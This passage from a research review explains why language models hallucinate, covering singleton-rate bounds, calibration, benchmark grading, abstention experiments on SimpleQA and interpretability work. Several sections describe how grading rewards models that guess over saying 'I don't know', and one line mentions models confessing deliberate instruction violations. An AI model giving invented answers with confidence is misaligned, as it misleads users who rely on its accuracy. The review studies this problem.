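The theorem assumes error-free training data, but real data contains errors, which the researchers expect to raise the error rate above the bound. According to Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), he assumes clean data to show that errors in the data aren't the only cause of hallucination. The theorem also assumes a single wording for each fact, and the OpenAI paper predicts more hallucination when there are several. Multiple wordings also complicate the counting, because a program that treats "born on 1 April" and "birthday: 1/4" as different facts will find too many singletons.

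The bound assumes that facts follow no pattern. Where they do follow one, as with nationalities, a model can guess well and may make fewer errors than the bound predicts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who always eat the same lunch. They also note that most real documents contain several facts, which could reduce hallucination.

Users don't ask about topics in the same proportions as the training data covers them. The OpenAI paper suggests that this mismatch may cause more errors, but it could also cause fewer. If most users ask about Einstein and other famous people, the error rate they encounter could be well below the minimum for questions that match the training data's proportions.

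The Good-Turing estimate also needs independent samples, and developers undermine that independence when they repeat or remove pages while preparing the data. If a developer repeats every birthday page four times, no birthday appears exactly once, but the model has learned nothing about anyone new. Removing duplicates deletes extra copies of pages about Einstein, so facts that appear only once make up a larger share of what is left. The estimate therefore needs counts from something close to the original sample, not counts of how often the model saw each fact in training.

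Calibration is the best-supported assumption. If the share of a model's output above the threshold differed from the share of real text above it, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions. Horokh and Rizzo calculate that the rate at which this scaling changes the training loss equals δ. So δ should be near zero once training has reached a minimum of the loss, at least if the model can make this adjustment and isn't just fitting its training examples.

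Experiments support this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. This evidence is indirect because it concerns a model's confidence in its answers to questions, whereas Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration compares everything a model might write with everything in real text, which is often too much to compute.

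### Why an assistant can escape the bound

The minimum applies only to calibrated models, and assistants don't have to be calibrated in this sense. The OpenAI paper gives the example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". Its miscalibration, δ, is large because "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in real text, so the theorem permits an error rate of zero.

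Post-training tends to reduce calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Putting the questions in a chat format made calibration slightly worse still.

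Poor calibration doesn't prevent hallucination, however, since an overconfident model can still make up a birthday. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, tie hallucination more directly to the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. To avoid hallucination in this setting, post-training has to make a model keep to what it has learned or abstain. Kalai and his co-authors argue separately that current grading discourages abstention.

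### Why more data may not lower the singleton rate

If a developer keeps sampling from the same sources, the singleton rate should fall, though perhaps very slowly. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many collections a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. That fraction is measured over distinct entities, so it isn't the singleton rate.

A standard mathematical model shows the difference. Suppose there are infinitely many facts, and the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i^1.1. About 91% of the distinct facts in any large sample will appear exactly once. The singleton rate still falls as the sample size N grows, roughly in proportion to N^−0.09, so ten times as much data would reduce a rate of 20% to about 16%.

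New sources can raise the singleton rate. Suppose a developer has a million birthday statements, of which 200,000 are singletons, and adds a million obituaries, each giving the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate rises from 20% to 60%. The model has information about a million more people and needn't do worse on any question it could answer before. The minimum error rate rises because a larger share of the questions it covers are about obscure people. Researchers therefore can't rank two models by their singleton rates without also comparing the questions those rates cover.

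### Experiments with controlled repetition

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. To vary the rate, they drew the number of copies of each fact from Pareto distributions of different shapes, in which most facts get few copies and a small number get very many. They also tried Gaussian and Poisson distributions, but these didn't produce a wide enough range of rates.

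Miao and Kearns first tested bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 new entries. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why an error rate of 50% is consistent with a singleton rate of 100%.

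However, bigram models also make errors for a reason the theorem doesn't depend on. If a co-star appears in two films, the model may follow the co-star's name with the film that the first actor wasn't in, because it no longer takes the first actor into account. Miao and Kearns found that models that looked further back hallucinated less.

They then fine-tuned four older language models (two T5 and two GPT-2) on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six other details, such as a birth date and an employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to less hallucination, and also to faster learning.

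These results fit the statistical argument and the coverage view equally well. The training sets were all the same size, so those with fewer singletons also repeated their facts more often. A model might hallucinate less because fewer facts are missing from its training data or because it has learned the repeated ones better. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to distinguish errors about facts in the training data from errors about facts outside it.

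Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the data. In the bigram experiments, giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. Giving extra weight to every example had no effect because the relative frequencies stayed the same. In the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

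The best timing for repetition differed between designs. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most current chatbots, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while repetition late in training increased it. Repetition at both stages didn't help any of the four models.

Miao and Kearns think the method works by making a model more likely to produce facts it has learned with high confidence. If so, the model may hallucinate less in free writing without knowing more, because it writes more often about the 500 people whose biographies it saw repeatedly and less often about everyone else. Miao and Kearns acknowledge this risk of bias.

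### The cost of removing singletons

A developer might try to reduce hallucination by deleting every fact that appears only once in the training data. But the model would then not learn those facts, and users could still ask about them.

Under the original theory, a model can make almost no discoveries, because the theory treats all statements missing from the training data as equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't confirm or rule out. A model that proposes these candidates will make some discoveries and some errors. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery.

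They tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements and some target properties, and had to name the exact material. The training materials came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the genetics task, a model had to propose a single edit to a 200-base DNA sequence that would give it a specified activity in three cell types.

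In both tasks, the models recovered more of the correct answers as the singleton rate rose. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also measured hallucination on materials from the earlier version of the database that weren't in the training set, and found that it rose along with discovery. With three or five passes through the training data instead of one, calibration error was higher at high singleton rates, and the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat as the singleton rate rose.

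"Singleton" has a looser meaning in this work. In the materials task, it is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears once, and several materials can share the same combination. In the genetics task, it is a sequence with no close match in the training set. Both subjects, unlike birthdays, have patterns that a model can learn.

The researchers also checked whether variety, rather than singletons, explained the result. They compared training sets of 10,000 examples that each covered 5,000 element combinations, and discovery still increased with the singleton rate. However, this comparison also changed how evenly the examples were spread. With no singletons, every combination had two examples. At a singleton rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. Some of the improvement could come from the combinations with more examples.

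If the result holds more widely, replacing rare training material with repeated material may reduce a model's false statements but also its discoveries. Guessing a birthday has no comparable benefit, so the best singleton rate may depend on the subject and how people use the model.

### What a developer would have to count

To apply the theorem, researchers need to know how many facts of a given type appear only once in the training data, and how many training examples state facts of that type. The counts must treat different wordings of a fact as the same fact and use the data as it was before the developer repeated any sources. Researchers can't get either number from the total size of the training data.

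Suppose two developers each have 10 million birthday statements. In the first developer's data, 2 million are singletons, meaning facts seen only once, so the minimum error rate for a calibrated base model is 15.3%. The second has only 50,000 singletons, a rate of 0.5%, which is too low for the bound to give a minimum above zero. Developers would need to disclose only a range for the number of statements, because going from 10 million to 100 million at a singleton rate of 20% raises the minimum by only 2.7 points. The singleton rate matters much more, since each extra point adds a full point to the minimum.

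Open text collections can't easily supply the missing information. Kandpal and colleagues found that the ranking of facts by frequency is largely the same across collections, but the number of facts that appear exactly once also depends on a collection's size and how its developer removed duplicates.

Researchers would also need access to the base model, because the bound doesn't apply to the assistant that users see. They would need a measure of the base model's miscalibration as well. Miao and Kearns derived a version of the bound that uses only the training sample and the probabilities the model assigns, so a developer could calculate it without knowing the true distribution of facts. The developer could then publish the result and the singleton counts without releasing any training text.

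## The view that training and grading reward guessing

The bound based on facts seen only once applies to base models, but most people use assistants, which can decline to answer. According to a third explanation, coverage decides what a model doesn't know, and post-training decides whether it says so. We can write this as a product:

wrong answers, as a share of all questions = knowledge gap × guessing share

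The knowledge gap is the share of questions the model would get wrong if it had to answer all of them. The guessing share is the share of those questions that it answers instead of declining. If the guessing share is zero, the model makes no false statements, however large its knowledge gap. Jung and Gonen used invented concepts, which fixed the knowledge gap at 100%, so the tenfold difference they found between models came entirely from the guessing share.

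### Why a guess never scores worse

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and none if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues proved in *Nature* in April 2026 that the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model knows. Their proof assumes that the list of possible answers is finite, and that the grader accepts at least one of them and never accepts an abstention. Under these assumptions, at least one answer must have some chance of being accepted, while an abstention has none.

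"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 90% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

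Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. A model given the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, whereas a model trained for one hidden penalty will answer too often or too rarely under another.

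They also surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

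The survey shows what the tests reward, but not that this makes developers' models guess. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed indirect cause is that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores, so methods that increase abstention look like failures. A developer could test this directly by post-training one base model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and keeping everything else the same.

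### The same model under two instructions

Kalai and colleagues came close to isolating the share of errors that comes from guessing in an experiment on GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They gave both models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit. The percentages differ from those OpenAI published for these models, but the pattern is the same. The last column is calculated from their results.

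| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of about a twelfth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

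The instruction can't have changed what GPT-5-mini learned in training, yet its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77% of all questions. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar knowledge gaps, about 78% and about 80%. But without any mention of scoring, GPT-5-mini answered only about 27% of the questions in its gap, while o4-mini answered about 96%. Almost all of the difference in their hallucination rates therefore comes from how often they abstained.

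GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the test's questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. It was therefore right on about 9% of the extra questions, compared with 43% of those it answered without being told to guess. The model evidently has some internal signal, though an imperfect one, of which questions it can answer correctly.

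### Familiar names

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, has found part of this mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features became active for films, cities, songs and athletes the model could recall facts about, and others for those it couldn't. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about famous subjects, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about unknown ones.

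The features found using the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal of familiarity and that post-training links this signal to the response "I don't know".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for a familiar name suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model therefore answers "basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it declines because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers suppressed the "can't answer" features themselves, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

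The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that other people wrote. Apparently, it had learned to recognise his name, which was enough to suppress the refusal, but not which papers he wrote.

This could explain why *HalluHard* found fewer abstentions on obscure items than on nonexistent ones. But both studies of internal features used fairly small models from 2024, so current models may not use the same mechanism. The methods used on Claude also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the Anthropic researchers tried.

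### Teaching facts after pretraining

Post-training can also cause hallucination by teaching a model to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on question-and-answer pairs. They tested which answers the model already knew, then varied the share of pairs that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it began to fail questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had by then learned mainly the familiar pairs. The 2025 OpenAI paper summarises the result as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise.

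One interpretation is that the new pairs teach a general habit of giving answers that the model's knowledge doesn't support. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that, as questions become less familiar, a model's responses drift towards those it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. The model gives specific answers if those training examples contained them, and tends to answer "I don't know" if that was the response in the examples.

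Both studies used models that are now old, and fine-tuning on a few thousand questions is much simpler than the post-training of a current assistant. They still point to a practical problem that Yona and colleagues raised again in 2026. A fixed set of fine-tuning examples labels some questions "I don't know", but the correct labels depend on what the model knows when it is trained on them. An outdated label can teach a model to deny knowledge it has, or to answer when it has none. Developers would need to rebuild the examples for each model, and perhaps again during training.

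### Current models

The most useful regular figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson and colleagues, which tests models without tools on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, so it is close to the guessing share.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest reasoning setting. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. If Sol had answered 50% of all questions correctly, it would have answered 46% wrongly, and Astra about 23%. Astra gives about half as many wrong answers at any plausible starting accuracy, and the 4-point gain explains only a small part of that drop.

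This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with GPT-5-mini, because Astra is a new model and may have had different training data. OpenAI could have changed both the training-data coverage and how often the model abstains.

The hallucination rate can also rise as a model learns more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. If the 7 points refer to the net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) and Opus 4.8 got 45% right, then Opus 5 got about 55% right, and wrong answers rose only from about 20% to 23% of all questions. Much of the increase in the rate would then come from Opus 5 having fewer questions left to get wrong.

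In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which omits questions that had become too easy. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, and it can presumably answer very few of the questions correctly, but it can still achieve a low rate by declining to answer. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a Māori question, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

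The two Gemini models got at most 4% of all questions wrong, compared with about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. But they can't have got more than about 65% right, compared with Fable's 79%, or their net scores would have been higher than the third-placed score of 64. Which model is the better choice therefore depends on whether a user wants the most right answers or the fewest wrong ones.

Scores on the public and private halves of the new question set are almost identical across 86 models (a correlation of 0.991), so there is little sign that developers have trained on the published questions.

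Some leaderboards have begun to reward abstention since the *Nature* survey. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on this test at 10% of the company's main index and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. This changes the incentives, but a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly, because the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. These results add 10.04 points to its index score. If it correctly answers ten of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, and its contribution falls to 10.00 points. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would never lower a model's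 score for a correct answer.

### Why coverage still matters

Differences in abstention show that coverage alone doesn't explain hallucination, but coverage may still matter because the gaps in a model's knowledge limit how many false statements it can make. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 answered every *AA-Omniscience* question it currently declines, it would get at most 21% of the questions wrong. On SimpleQA, o4-mini could get about 80% wrong, and its actual error rate was close to that limit.

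Coverage may also affect the guessing share. If familiar names suppress refusals, the number of false statements could be highest at middling levels of coverage. Imagine a model that meets some subjects nowhere in training, others a few times and others thousands of times:

| Mentions in training | Knowledge gap | Guessing share | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10% |
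| A few | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Thousands | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

These invented figures show how an overall comparison of coverage with hallucination could show almost no relationship even if coverage strongly affected both factors. Using a correlation assumes that hallucination consistently rises or consistently falls as coverage increases.

Researchers could avoid this problem by asking every question twice, once with an instruction to guess and once without. The instruction would nearly eliminate abstentions, so those answers would show how the knowledge gap changes with the number of mentions. The answers given without it would then show how willingness to answer changes.

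### Whether models can tell what they know

If grading is the main problem, better grading should reduce hallucination with few drawbacks. Yona and colleagues doubt this, conjecturing that models cannot separate their true answers from their false ones and that most of the recent progress has come from teaching models more facts.

The argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, so it could remove the false 40% only by withholding every answer.

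Real models do better than this. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model whose confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, near the bottom of the range they found in the literature. Reducing its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. These figures fit an error rate measured over all questions, including those the model declines. On that reading, a model that began with 75 right and 25 wrong answers to 100 questions would end with about 36 right and 5 wrong, and decline 59. A model that ranked answers correctly 85% of the time, the top of the range, would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss became negligible only at 95% or above.

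Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The figures below are calculated from their scores when no scoring rule was stated. They are shares of all questions, before and after adding this check.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
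| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Every model lost right answers, as Yona and colleagues would expect. But GPT-5 lost only one in seven of its right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones. That is a better trade-off than in the simulation, though the simulation aimed to remove four fifths of the errors, and removing the last errors probably loses the most right answers. A developer judging by accuracy alone would still have rejected the check for all four models. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score. This was true even with no penalty for errors, because they then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

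However, stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered. The experiment didn't test whether training under such penalties would fix this.

The results for current models are mixed evidence for the conjecture. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, even the best model scored only slightly above zero, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder set of questions. Most of that improvement must come from knowledge, because getting fewer questions wrong can't by itself produce a score of 67. But GPT-6 Astra gave half as many wrong answers as its predecessor with little change in accuracy. This is probably because a model that guesses at nearly everything can first stop answering the questions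 it has almost no chance of getting right. GPT-5-mini's 9% success rate on such questions suggests that a model loses few correct answers this way. Going from few errors to almost none may mean losing many more.

Yona and colleagues also cite work in which developers trained models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of their instructions but not hallucinations, perhaps because nothing inside the model marked those answers as false. Other researchers think that models hold better information about the truth of their answers than current methods extract. If they are right, models could avoid errors by abstaining while withholding far fewer correct answers, without any new training data.

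Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and express doubt than abstain. A model would say it was unsure whenever it would be likely to contradict itself if asked again. It would need to report only its own consistency, which is easier than knowing whether it is right. Users would still get the correct answers that they would lose under strict abstention. However, a false answer with a warning is still a hallucination on the plain definition, so this would reduce the harm from hallucinations more than their number. People may also prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues address this objection by suggesting short warnings attached to a particular date or line of code.

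Neither abstention nor warnings can catch an error that a model makes consistently and with high confidence. Yona and colleagues see no remedy for those errors except giving the model more knowledge.

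## The view that frequent associations and false data cause errors

According to the fourth explanation, many confident errors come from frequent associations and false statements in the training data rather than from gaps in it. More data of the same kind would fix neither problem, because it would add common associations and false statements as fast as it added true statements.

### How a common association wins

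Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give an example from OLMo-7B, an open model. The prompt describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and ends with "He is El". Elvis Crespo, a singer born in New York, fits, but mentioning the film makes the model more likely to continue with Elton John, who wrote songs for it and was born in England.

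The strength of an association can be measured as the logarithm of how many times more likely an output becomes when a certain phrase is in the prompt. If the phrases act independently, these logarithms add up. Suppose "Lion King" makes "Elton John" 50 times more likely than usual, and "born in New York" makes "Elvis Crespo" 20 times more likely. If the two names were otherwise equally common, a prompt with both phrases would favor Elton John by 2.5 to 1. If his name were also 40 times as common, the odds would be 100 to 1. Doubling all the training data would not change these odds.

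Errors about rare facts also fit this view. When no phrase in the prompt is strongly associated with either the right answer or a wrong one, the model chooses between them almost at random. In interference, the wrong association is strong, so the model can be confidently wrong.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) checked whether wrong answers favour popular names. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and measured each answer's popularity by the number of languages in which Wikipedia has a page on it. About 40–70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because about half would be more popular even if a model picked wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones.

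GPT-3.5's wrong answers about birthplaces tended to be more popular places than the correct ones. The median wrong answer had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct birthplaces, and the model kept naming the same cities. The reverse was true for films, where the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the median right one in 21. However, confidence in a wrong answer about a film or song tended to rise with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. Frequent pairings may therefore explain the model's confidence in some errors, even where popularity doesn't explain which error it makes.

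### Early evidence from inference tests

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models could identify when one statement follows from another. They gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B pairs such as "George Bush resided in Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They chose the first statement's verb phrase at random, so the second statement almost never followed from it. The models were still about twice as likely to accept the inference when they separately labeled the second statement as true. They apparently relied on memorized information instead of the given text.

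A second bias appeared when the researchers replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", which made it hard for a model to use its memory. The models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to accept a false inference if the first statement's verb phrase was rarer than the second's. This shortcut often works in ordinary text, where specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs.

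Greater exposure to a name could even make a model worse at this task. GPT-3.5 identified 92% of the valid inferences with the original names, 67% after the researchers swapped in rare names and 55% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so post-training can't have caused their biases. But the researchers had no access to most of the training data, so they took word frequencies from Google's collection of scanned books and used each model's own answers to test whether it had memorised a statement.

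### Overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, trained models on conflicting patterns to measure this kind of interference. In one task, a model learned the locations of invented events from questions that all had the same form. The training data might contain ten events in Dubai for every one in Istanbul. The researchers measured how often the model placed Istanbul events in Dubai, then divided this rate by the share of Dubai events it placed correctly, so that a model that had learned little would not seem resistant to the effect. They call the effect overshadowing, because the common part of the question determines the answer even when another part should change it.

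| Relative hallucination rate | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, locations | 51% | 59% | 68% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B, dates | 46% | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Pythia 410M, locations | 30% | 34% | 43% | 60% |
| Pythia 410M, dates | 17% | 19% | 22% | 26% |

Much the same team fitted a formula to the effect the following year. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens and found:

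relative hallucination rate = α × log(P/P₀)

P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. For Llama 2 on locations, the table implies about 7 points per doubling. The researchers found similar relationships with model size and with the length of the question relative to the part that distinguishes the rare case. Their fitted lines predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on sentences with an average error of 8%.

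The fine-tuning experiments distinguish this explanation from the coverage view because each group of examples contained one rare statement, whether it had 2 common statements or 100. Training exposed the model to the rare statement equally often at every ratio. If only the exposure count mattered, the model's error rate should have stayed the same, but it rose with the proportion of common statements.

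The formula is less certain, partly because each task had only ten rare statements at each ratio. The line for Llama 2 would also reach 100% at a ratio of about 1,300 to 1. A famous name can easily be more than 1,300 times as common as an obscure one, so the relationship must level off somewhere. Finally, the events had no real connection to their locations, which made "Dubai" a sensible default.

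The claim that overshadowing is worse in larger models rests partly on comparisons between different model families. Within the Pythia family, the 2024 experiments on random sequences gave average rates of 77% for the smallest model, 78–79% for the next three and 82% for the largest. That is a small increase for a model 17 times the size, and at a ratio of 100 to 1 the largest model did slightly better than the smallest.

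A method that recovers the rare facts without further training gives better evidence that the models had stored them. When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The method runs the question again with "African" hidden, then lowers the scores of answers that are just as likely without the word. On questions about dates, it raised Llama 2's accuracy from 41% to 65%, a larger gain than a model that had never learned the dates could have made.

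The evidence from real training data is much more limited. The researchers asked OLMo for people who met two conditions. Its list of outstanding female AI scientists, for example, included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In Dolma, OLMo's training data, the researchers counted 431 mentions of the male combination and none of the female one. A simple lack of data would explain that example just as well. They report only five such prompts, and in the other four, both combinations have counts above zero.

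### Prompt evidence against pretraining frequency

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, developed a mathematical account of this competition. In their model, a prompt activates a cue and a relation that usually goes with it. One of their examples describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The right answer depends on the "not", but training data overwhelmingly links relativity with Einstein. Under their assumptions:

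P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(shortcut) / π(right)

Here π is how often each combination of cue and relation occurs in pretraining, and ≳ means "at least approximately". If the shortcut is 50 times as common as the right combination, the wrong answer is at least about 50 times as likely as the right one.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. Hu and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, in which the prompt can favour the right answer but only up to some limit. A large enough difference in frequency then still produces the wrong answer. The theory can't show how often the difference is that large.

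Researchers tested the account by pairing scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models had to choose between the two names without web search. Separate questions tested whether each model knew the relevant facts about the two scientists.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices where the model knew both facts |
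|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% of errors |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 80% |

Gemini's low error rate may partly reflect its role in writing the questions. Across the other models, between a third and three fifths of errors were about facts the model gave correctly when asked directly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, errors fell to 3.4% or less, and to zero in six of the eight settings. Strong evidence in the prompt can therefore override the answers that pretraining makes more likely.

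These results show that models fail to use facts they know, but not that frequency is the reason. Hu and colleagues could not count anything in the models' training data, so they used measures of fame such as Wikipedia page views. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions. GPT-5.2 with high thinking got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The researchers conclude that the link between a person and a particular prize or institution matters, not overall fame. A simpler explanation, from the coverage view, is that a model knows more about a famous person, so it can rule that person out more easily.

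An earlier study also found that popularity had little effect on errors about facts a model knows. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorted 200 errors into uncertain responses, irrelevant information and wrong names. The type of error did not correlate significantly with the subject's Wikipedia page views, and recall failed only slightly more often for less-viewed subjects.

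### The same fact in two directions

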